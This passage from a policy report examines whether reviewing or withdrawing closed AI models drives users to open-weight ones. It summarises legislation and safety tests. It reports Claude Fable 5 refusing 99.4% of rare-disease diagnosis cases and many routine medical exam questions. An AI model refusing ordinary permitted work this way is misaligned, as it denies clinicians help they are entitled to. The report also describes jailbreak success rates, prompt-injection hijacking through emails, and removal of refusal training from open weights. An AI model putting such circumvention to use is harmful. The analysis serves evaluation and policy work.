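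Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at broader measures of activity, at developers without a listed organisation and at the following working days. Of the 16 estimates in their main table, only this one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests.

The finding did not hold in Kreitmeir and Raschky's next version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison group. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who did only slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban. They suggest that these less experienced developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

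In the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for attempts to get around the ban. On the first working day after it began, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index. Use of Tor bridges, which hide the fact that someone is using the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% over the week, but ordinary Tor use did not change. These estimates compare Italy with a weighted combination of other European countries that had followed a similar trend before the ban. In the 2024 version, they call the evidence of circumvention tentative.

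Some Italians seem to have responded to the ChatGPT ban by looking for a way around it, which was possible because the ban applied only in Italy. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere in June 2026, a VPN would not have restored access. Customers who wanted a model of that quality had to use another one or wait, which should make substitution more common than it was in Italy.

Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all remained available in Italy, but neither version of the paper measures how many people moved to them or to open-weight models. The case is also an imperfect guide to the present, because AI tools were much weaker in 2023 and businesses depended on them less. It still offers a research design and a reason to be cautious about early results, since the first version of the paper appeared within three weeks of the ban and a larger sample overturned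 its main finding.

### What a convincing study of June 2026 would need

The Italian design won't work directly, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in every country at once. Researchers would have to compare customers instead. Some had sent much of their work to Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, while others had stayed with Opus 4.8 and lost nothing. Both groups could use GLM-5.2 from the same day. With daily records for each customer, a researcher could estimate:

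open-weight use = customer + day + γ·(reliance on Fable 5 × withdrawal) + error

The customer term accounts for lasting differences between customers, and the day term for events that affected all of them equally. The coefficient γ (gamma) then measures how much more the affected customers turned to open-weight models during the withdrawal.

The weakness is that people who try a new Claude model on its first day probably also try new Chinese models early. They might have adopted GLM-5.2 even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. Ramp found that businesses on the platforms offering open models spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times the figure for the median business that buys AI, so enthusiasm for new models is a serious concern. One remedy is to measure the response of early Claude adopters to a previous open-weight release that did not coincide with a restriction, such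 as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and subtract that response from γ.

The study would need to cover all the places where a customer buys AI. OpenRouter's data includes a customer's requests to GLM-5.2 but not a contract with Anthropic, so a company that adds an open-weight model looks the same as one that replaces a closed model with it. The study should also count completed tasks where possible. If a task that takes 16,000 tokens on GPT-5.5 takes 42,000 on GLM-5.2, moving it to GLM-5.2 more than doubles the token count even though the work is the same.

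Fable 5's return on 1 July offers a second test. If customers had switched only because they lost access, some should have come back. If they had found a cheaper alternative that met their needs, most should have stayed away. Anthropic changed the usage limits and filters at the same time, so the comparison would work best for customers those changes hardly affected.

For GPT-5.6, the natural comparison is between companies that got into the preview and similar ones that had to wait. OpenAI and the government chose the preview companies, which presumably differed from the rest, so researchers would need to know how they were chosen. A list of applicants that the government cleared in batches, for reasons unrelated to their use of AI, would be much more informative.

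Even a study with all of this would mostly describe ordinary customers. To learn whether the restrictions moved people who intend harm, researchers would have to start from accounts that Anthropic had flagged for suspected misuse and find out where their owners went next. Anthropic can see when an account is no longer used, and a hosting provider can see when a new one is opened, but the companies would have to share customer records to link the two. A person who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it at home would appear in neither company's data.

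## Safety tests: what changes when a user moves to an open-weight model

Someone who moves from a leading American closed model to a Chinese open-weight one will probably meet fewer refusals when they ask about hacking or biology. If they run the model on their own machine, they can remove the refusals that remain. This matters a great deal for the few people who intend harm but very little for most customers. Strict safeguards can also push legitimate users away, as a test of Claude Fable 5 on medical questions shows.

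### Three ways to run the same model

A customer can use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, through another hosting provider or on their own machine. The model is the same each time, but different people control the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Developer's service | Another hosting provider | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In place | In place unless the host changes the model | In place until the user removes it |
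| Filters on requests and answers | Developer decides | Host decides | None unless the user adds one |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer can do both | Host can do both | Nobody can do either |
| Fixes for new flaws | Developer can update the model for everyone | Host decides whether to install them | User decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Host can stop offering it, but others may continue | Nobody can withdraw it |

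Refusal training is the only safeguard included in a model's weights, and the provider's filters may matter more. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine and risky life-science tasks and recorded whether the provider's filter or the model itself refused. The filter accounted for more of the refusals in most of the combinations of model and agent software tested. If that holds generally, a model loses much of its protection when it runs outside a filtered service, even if no one has tampered with it.

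There is less evidence about hosting providers. They can add their own filters, and The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model for screening text and images. But ten or more hosts may sell access to the same popular model, so a customer blocked by one host can try another.

### Tests of GLM-5.2

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI used Z.ai's service or ran the weights itself. If it used the service, Z.ai's own filters also let the tasks through.

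CAISI's results were more mixed. It first sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI then set ten longer tasks in which the model had to build an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. With only ten tasks, though, a model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none.

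SaferAI's result and CAISI's are compatible if SaferAI's tasks also lacked an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2's training seems to make it refuse people who state a malicious purpose, which gives some protection against the least careful misusers. It gives much less protection against anyone who presents an attack as ordinary technical work, which is a plausible cover because security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons.

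In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so some of the detailed ones could be useless.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. This is a fair comparison for a user who switches to running the model on their own machine. It may overstate the change for a customer who switches to a hosting provider with filters, and CAISI warns that tests through such a service could give different results. The comparison also understates what a determined user could get by removing GLM-5.2's refusal training, which CAISI left intact.

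AISI ran hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without going through either developer's service, and the results suggest the same conclusion. Safeguards barely interfered, and V4 Pro's occasional refusals did not stop the tests.

### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that for two weeks before publishing the weights, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in a similar way, but Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

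Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against the Claude models, which had their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 gives malicious people significantly more hacking capability, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it presumably knows a lot about simple attacks on Claude and has had time to block them. A more persistent attacker might have found an attack that worked, so the zero for Claude is less informative than the 64% to 100% range for GLM-5.3.

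### Closed models' safeguards also fail

The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. A user who switches from one of those models to GLM-5.2 may therefore escape fewer effective safeguards than one who switches from Opus 4.7.

The academic comparison *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested refusals by putting 631 biosecurity prompts to 32 models, once each, and reports that flagship closed services were as permissive as open-weight models. It notes that a low refusal rate does not by itself mean high risk, since a model can comply and still produce something that would not work.

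The two tests used different prompts and models, which may explain why this result seems to contradict CAISI's. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* included some older models, such as GLM-3-Turbo and GLM-4.6, and counted the GLM models as closed because it reached them through a developer's service. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models from 2026 that had their current filters on. The gap probably varies a good deal with the type of request and the closed model the user leaves.

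Refusal rates also leave out monitoring, which a private machine lacks, so equal refusal rates don't imply equal risk.

These results are relevant to *m* in the break-even formula, the harm of malicious use on an open model relative to its harm on an unvetted closed one. Suppose a determined attacker gets past the closed model's safeguards half the time and the open model's every time, but the open model's answers are half as useful. Then *m* is 1, and vetting cannot backfire, no matter what share of malicious users leaves. If the closed model instead stops nine attempts in ten, *m* is 5, and vetting could easily backfire. None of the published tests measures determined attackers' success rates on both kinds of model, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

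### When Fable 5 refused medical questions

Safeguards that stop more harmful requests usually stop more harmless ones too. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues found an extreme example, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). They tested Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of biomedical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

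One set contains 1,122 rare-disease cases. Each gives a patient's symptoms, and the model has to list the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 cases (99.4%). The other three models refused none, and their first suggestion was correct in 21% to 28% of cases.

Fable 5's refusals extended beyond rare diseases. It refused 17% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts and 12% of specialist board-exam questions. None of the other models refused more than 0.4% of any of these sets. Counting refusals, Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing questions, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was at least as accurate as the others.

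Rewording the request helped little. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that cast the model as a clinical support system and resubmitted all 1,115 refused cases. Fable 5 answered 104 of them.

Anthropic says its filter for biology and chemistry that could help malicious people affects fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The refused cases that Okonkwo and colleagues reviewed were mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which doctors routinely diagnose. They could not tell from outside Anthropic whether this filter caused the refusals. Anthropic says that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 refused requests across the study's question sets came back labelled as Fable 5. The study used Anthropic's developer interface, so people using its apps may have had a different experience.

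Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question only once, so they don't know how often Fable 5's response would change if they repeated the question. Their breakdown of the rare-disease refusals also appears to contain an error. They report refusal rates of 49% to 99.7% for the four collections the cases came from and attribute them to the original prompt, but these rates correspond to 1,011 refusals in total, which is the figure for the reworded prompt. The headline count of 1,115 doesn't depend on this breakdown.

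The results are for the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic sold after the model's return in July 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and the study cannot show whether those versions refuse the same questions.

A hospital that ran into these refusals would have had good reason to stop using Fable 5, even though the model was on sale and no review was holding it back. A review could make the problem worse if it required stricter filters for release. It could also reduce the problem by testing for unnecessary refusals, which developers might otherwise accept.

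But the study is evidence for leaving Fable 5, not for moving to an open-weight model. Okonkwo and colleagues did not test any open-weight models, and Opus 4.8, which comes from the same company as Fable 5, answered every rare-disease case. Hacking is different because several American companies restrict similar requests, so if one refuses a customer, the next may too.

### Ordinary customers

When a firm that runs a help desk or summarises contracts switches to an open-weight model, catastrophic risk barely changes. In practice, the switch affects data security and the quality of the model's work.

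Data security can improve or get worse, depending on how the firm runs the model. If the firm runs it on its own machines, no data goes back to the developer. If it uses a Chinese developer's service, its data goes to a company subject to Chinese law. Using an American hosting provider avoids sending the data to China, but the provider still has access to it.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* states that several Chinese open models write less secure code for some users than for others. This warning does not cover every open-weight model. A firm using an affected model might not notice a flaw until someone exploited it, but a firm that already reviews and tests its code should catch some of these problems.

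The Manhattan Institute also warns that Chinese models are far easier to hijack than American ones. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its owner's. The institute cites a September 2025 CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but newer models can do better. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, none succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

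The risk depends on which open model a firm picks. Lindy, the start-up that moved to DeepSeek V4, makes assistants for email and calendars, where hijacking matters most. CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 would have been the safest of the Chinese models it tested, not counting any protection Lindy adds itself.

A firm can limit the damage whichever model it uses. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A hijacked assistant can do much less harm if it can read a calendar but not send email.

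### Defenders

Security teams have the clearest reason to switch, because much of their work looks like an attack. After a break-in at Hugging Face, refusals led the company to turn to GLM-5.2, and anyone who has to study malicious software could face the same refusals.

Users who move to an open-weight model give up capability. On CAISI's full exploit-building test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. But CAISI ran the two American models with their filters off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A defender with special access loses a lot by moving to GLM-5.2, but one without it may have no better option if the stronger models refuse the task.

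The conditions that vetting sets therefore affect defenders more than a short delay does. Requiring stricter hacking filters would make closed models less useful to defenders, unless reviewers also required developers to give defenders access.

People in the field disagree about whether open models help defenders overall. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster, and that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who could put GLM-5.2 to use within days and most hospitals do not.

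### People who intend harm

People who intend harm gain the most from weaker safeguards, but how much they gain depends on their skill and hardware. GLM-5.2 would refuse most hacking requests from the least skilled, who state their aims openly and use the model unmodified, although they might learn more from it about biology. Someone who can run the model privately and remove its safety training avoids both refusals and monitoring.

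There is still disagreement about how dangerous the best open models are in such hands. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports the warning, suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, citing Kimi K3's failure to run arbitrary code in the British and American tests. That result is somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a later model from a different company.

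Some attackers probably chose open models long ago because they were cheaper, as many start-ups did. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The difference would matter to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, and who would also prefer not to have an account that a company can inspect.

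But there is evidence that some worrying use takes place on closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a September 2026 revelation that Claude was used "in ways that could support" biological weapons. This suggests that the availability of open models has not drawn all such users away from closed ones, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon.

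Known cases of misuse don't reliably show which models attackers choose, because private use of an open model leaves no record with any developer. Most known cases could involve closed models even if most malicious users had already moved to open ones. No reliable count exists, so no one knows what share of malicious users still use closed models or what share vetting would drive away.

An attacker who mainly wants privacy or a low price already has reason to use an open model, and vetting adds little to that reason. Vetting might displace attackers who instead want the best model available and expect to get past its safeguards. A delayed release gives them a reason to look elsewhere for a month or two, but stricter safeguards could give them one for as long as those safeguards stay in place.

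## Legal texts: which models current and proposed reviews cover

A review gives users a reason to move to open-weight models only if it delays or restricts closed models but not open ones. The voluntary American review reportedly meets that condition, because it exempts open-weight models. The mandatory proposals treat the two more evenly, as far as their terms are known, but none clearly binds an American company that hosts a foreign developer's model. Congress had passed none of these proposals at the start of December 2026.

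### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies and, if it does, let officials examine it for up to 30 days.

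They are free to decline. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it mentions the publication and distribution of models as well as their release.

The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview, the length of OpenAI's preview for GPT-5.6, would delay public release by 43 days, unless some of the review overlapped with its own testing.

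The wait could have been much longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. A 90-day delay could have used up nearly all the lead closed models had when Kimi K3 came out.

The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models or between American and foreign developers. An American company could submit an open-weight model before publishing it. A Chinese company could in principle do the same, although it seems very unlikely that one would give the NSA an unreleased model. Hosting providers have no role in the review. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

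Two other parts of the order affect people who might otherwise switch to open-weight models. One directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so they would have less need for an open model. The other directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It applies equally to OpenAI customers and people running private copies of open-weight models, but only after the crime.

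### The limits of presidential authority

The order is voluntary at least partly because the president may lack the power to make it mandatory. Ball and Frazier (2026) made this argument in *Kicking the Tires* a month before Trump signed the order. They considered three laws that a president might use to compel a review and found none a convincing basis for doing so.

Ball and Frazier take the Defense Production Act most seriously, since President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI testing. Title I of the act lets a president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, and Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical goods. Neither covers inspecting a product before its sale. Title VII seems closer because it lets the government gather information from companies, but officials normally use that power to look for weak points in supply chains. They conclude that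 none of the three titles covers forcing a company to hand over a model. They briefly dismiss the other two laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, because using them would require readings that courts would probably reject.

Their analysis is preliminary and does not cover export-control law, which the government used five weeks later to restrict Fable 5. The executive may therefore be able to force a model off the market even if it cannot require a developer to submit one for testing. This combination is worse for displacement to open-weight models because a withdrawal is abrupt.

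Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary test of two or three weeks at CAISI. If the test found a serious hacking risk, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use an existing emergency fund to help likely victims prepare. Ball and Frazier expected the leading laboratories to cooperate, because no company wants to be blamed for a cyberattack after skipping a government test, and because cooperation might prevent a mandatory system. Bad press and legislation in the United States are much less of a threat to a developer in China that publishes its weights.

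### The August framework

The agencies finished the detailed rules on 1 August. Three people familiar with them told POLITICO that the review would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). If they are right, the framework is narrower than the order, which contains no such exemption.

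Dahlkamp and colleagues report no official explanation for the exemption. They do mention that open models had not yet matched the best American ones, and that the administration was trying to manage security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technological race to China.

The first of these would be a weak justification. A model that is too poor at hacking to reach the NSA's threshold needs no exemption, because it is not a covered frontier model. The exemption matters only when an open-weight model is good enough to reach the threshold, which is also when a review would be most useful. Such a review is practical, because the developer of an open-weight model controls the file until publication, just as a closed developer does. If reviewers find a flaw before then, the developer can still fix it in every copy.

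The second consideration makes more sense. An American open-weight developer that waited 30 days would lose ground to Chinese rivals that did not, and the best American open-weight model was already well behind the best Chinese one. But critics make the same argument about closed models, and the framework applies it only to open ones.

The White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest laboratories. It was still unpublished on 9 September. Until the government releases the text, anonymous accounts are the only evidence for the exemption, and customers cannot estimate how long a review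 will delay a new model.

### The American AI Security Act

The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 is the proposal closest to the review that critics have in mind. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be broader than the one in Trump's order. The government could extend the 30-day review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

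A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This default would keep reviews from growing longer with each new model. It wouldn't limit the time a developer needs to make the recommended changes, which could take longer than the review.

The Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models". Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 reports a threshold for that term or any rule for open weights, and the bill's effect depends heavily on both. If the term includes open-weight models, an American developer would have to wait before publishing one, as Anthropic would before selling access to a new Claude. If it doesn't, the bill would give open-weight models a legal advantage, where they now have only the exemption in a voluntary framework.

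The bill also requires a review when a developer deploys a model after substantially modifying it. This requirement is simple to apply to a closed model with one owner, but for an open-weight model that thousands of people fine-tune, the regulations would have to define who counts as the developer of each version. A foreign company could also publish its weights without telling the NSA, and reviewers would then get the model on the same day as everyone else.

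### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require developers to report on their models and pay for outside checks, but it would not require government approval before a release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it grew out of an earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

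The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which must exceed 10²⁶ operations. Larger companies have more duties.

| Developer | Extra conditions, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
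| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed private body to assess its safety practices at least every six months |

The bill does not exempt open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely fits publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new report. A company that first sold a model as a closed service and later published the weights might therefore have to assess the model's risks again.

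The bill also covers foreign developers in principle, because it applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". The ordinary penalty is up to $1 million a day for each violation, but a Chinese laboratory with no American office or assets could probably ignore it. The bill does not stop Americans from downloading or hosting a model whose developer has failed to report.

A hosting provider that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its servers and sells access makes the model available to others, but the duties fall on the company that trained it. The bill is less clear about a host that fine-tunes the model first. It counts the computing power used for the original training and later fine-tuning together, so on one reading even a small adjustment to a large enough model could make the host a frontier developer.

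These reporting duties should push few users toward open-weight models. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so customers don't have to wait. The six-monthly assessments cover the company's practices and don't delay particular releases.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's emergency powers are more likely to send customers elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways the bill lists. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals possible. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than open models' average lag in early 2026. The secretary would have to lift an order early if the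 imminent risk had passed.

On paper, an order would extend to fine-tuned and compressed versions of the named model, including modified copies of an open-weight model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs (distillation). But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. An independent host that had downloaded the weights months earlier, a person running the model at home, and a rival laboratory that had distilled it would each have a good argument that they were acting alone.

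The secretary could also limit an order to particular customers, uses or channels, so approved defenders could keep using a model that the public no longer could. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another withdrawal like the one in June, although officials could still try to justify an export control on other grounds.

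The bill is ambiguous about how to treat a model when an open-weight model can already be used to do the same harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer facing an order could argue that any help an open-weight model gives is publicly available. But the bill also has a separate exclusion for information available from other sources, which applies only if the other source is not a foundation model. This suggests that its drafters didn't want developers to defend one AI model by pointing to another. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that an open-weight model could write the same exploit. A court might accept or reject that defence depending on which passage it preferred.

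### How a compute threshold treats open models

A threshold based on computing power can miss a capable model that was cheap to train. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at about:

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Suppose an open-weight model uses 60 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The result is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or one seventh of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Reinforcement learning after the main training run would add to the total, but it would have to multiply it sevenfold to bring the model within the bill.

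The bill lets regulators raise the threshold as technology changes but gives them no power to lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers that follow the frontier at lower cost, including several leading open-weight laboratories, are the most likely to stay below the threshold.

A capability threshold like the NSA's avoids this problem if it stays fixed, because an open model that trails by five months would reach it five months later and then need a review. If the threshold rises with the best model on the market, an open model that always trails may never reach it, no matter how dangerous the model becomes.

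### Proposals to block a release

Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would let the government block models it judges unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities" and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have such models. If the final text also defines coverage relative to the most advanced models, it could leave out open models for the reason just given. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

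Anthropic has given lawmakers its own draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also require testing and regular access for independent evaluators. A company spokesperson said the blocking power was for "the most powerful models", but The Business Times does not report how the draft treats published weights, foreign developers or hosts. Anthropic's main products are closed models, so it would gain commercially if the rules also bound its open-weight competitors and lose if they did not.

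An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Department of Energy testing before release for systems above a compute threshold, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the bill's text on Congress.wiki, covered developers include anyone who builds, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system. That could cover an American company that adapts a Chinese open-weight model and sells the result, which makes the definition broader than the FRONTIER Act's main one. A company that hosted the model unchanged would have a stronger argument that the definition doesn't cover it.

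### The bills in December 2026

The American AI Security Act was before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence, in mid-November. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns open weights or hosting providers.

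Any of these bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so the Republicans who led the Senate negotiations will lose their power to schedule votes and hearings.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act already denies its open-source exemption to the most capable models, while most of the American proposals leave unclear whether they would do the same. The act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the technical documentation that others must prepare, provided they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

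They lose that relief if the model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. Developers must then test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or tampering. The developer of the hypothetical model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would have these duties in Europe but not under the FRONTIER Act.

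The European system doesn't require approval before release, so customers have little reason to switch to open-weight models to avoid a delay. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release, but like any American regulator, it would have difficulty controlling weights that people have already downloaded. A company that merely hosts another developer's unmodified model generally doesn't take on the developer's duties.

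California's law on frontier developers uses the 10²⁶ threshold and does not exempt open-weight models. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that publishes a very large model would have fewer duties than Amazon. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires approval before release or is likely to affect which model a customer chooses.

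Federal law might replace such rules. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden such state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could have affected. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no three-year limit, but it would let states keep regulating companies that only deploy models, so a state could still set rules for hosting providers that don't train models themselves.

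### Coverage compared

The table shows how each rule treats a model that meets its capability or size threshold. "Hosted at home" means that a company in the United States, or in the EU for the European act, runs a foreign developer's open-weight model for customers.

| Rule | Closed US model | Open-weight US model | Foreign open-weight model hosted at home | Copy run privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
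| June executive order | Voluntary review | Voluntary review | Developer may volunteer; host has no role | No review |
| August framework, as reported | Voluntary review | Exempt | Exempt | No review |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory review, 30 to 60 days | Depends on Commerce's definition | Depends on the definition; no reported duty for hosts | No reported duty |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting | Required | Required | Required of the developer, hard to enforce; host exempt unless it counts as a developer | None |
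| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Can remove the model | Can stop the developer, but cannot recall copies | Binds the host only if it acts with the developer | Almost no reach |
| Senate and Anthropic drafts | Government could block release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Testing by the developer, no approval | Same | Same duties for the developer; generally none for the host | No developer duties |

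### Gaps that could move users

The third case is the gap most likely to affect ordinary customers. Under a mandatory 60-day review, a company waiting for the next Claude could start using a Chinese model through an American host the same day, if that model was good enough for the work. Congress could close this gap more easily than it could regulate a Chinese laboratory, because the host is an identifiable American business with customer records.

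The exemption for American open-weight models probably leads few users to switch to them now, because even the best are about six months behind the best closed models. It could influence developers more if Congress copied it into a mandatory law, although those with the most valuable closed models would still have little reason to publish their weights.

No review in the table covers private copies of a model after its weights are published, so a rule can affect the people who run those copies only through the developer, before publication. The government could act at that stage on American models by ending the exemption, but for foreign models it would need the developer or another government to cooperate.

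Emergency powers affect open and closed models differently even where the reporting rules treat them alike. An order could take a closed model away from every customer at once, while an equally dangerous open-weight model would stay available from independent hosts and on private machines.

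## Proposals to review open-weight models and the services that host them

Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass a review before anyone sells or distributes it in the United States. Hosting providers would have to drop any model that failed. This would probably keep failed models out of most American businesses but would do much less to stop people who intend harm. Reviewers would need a harder test for open-weight models than for closed ones.

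### One threshold for every model

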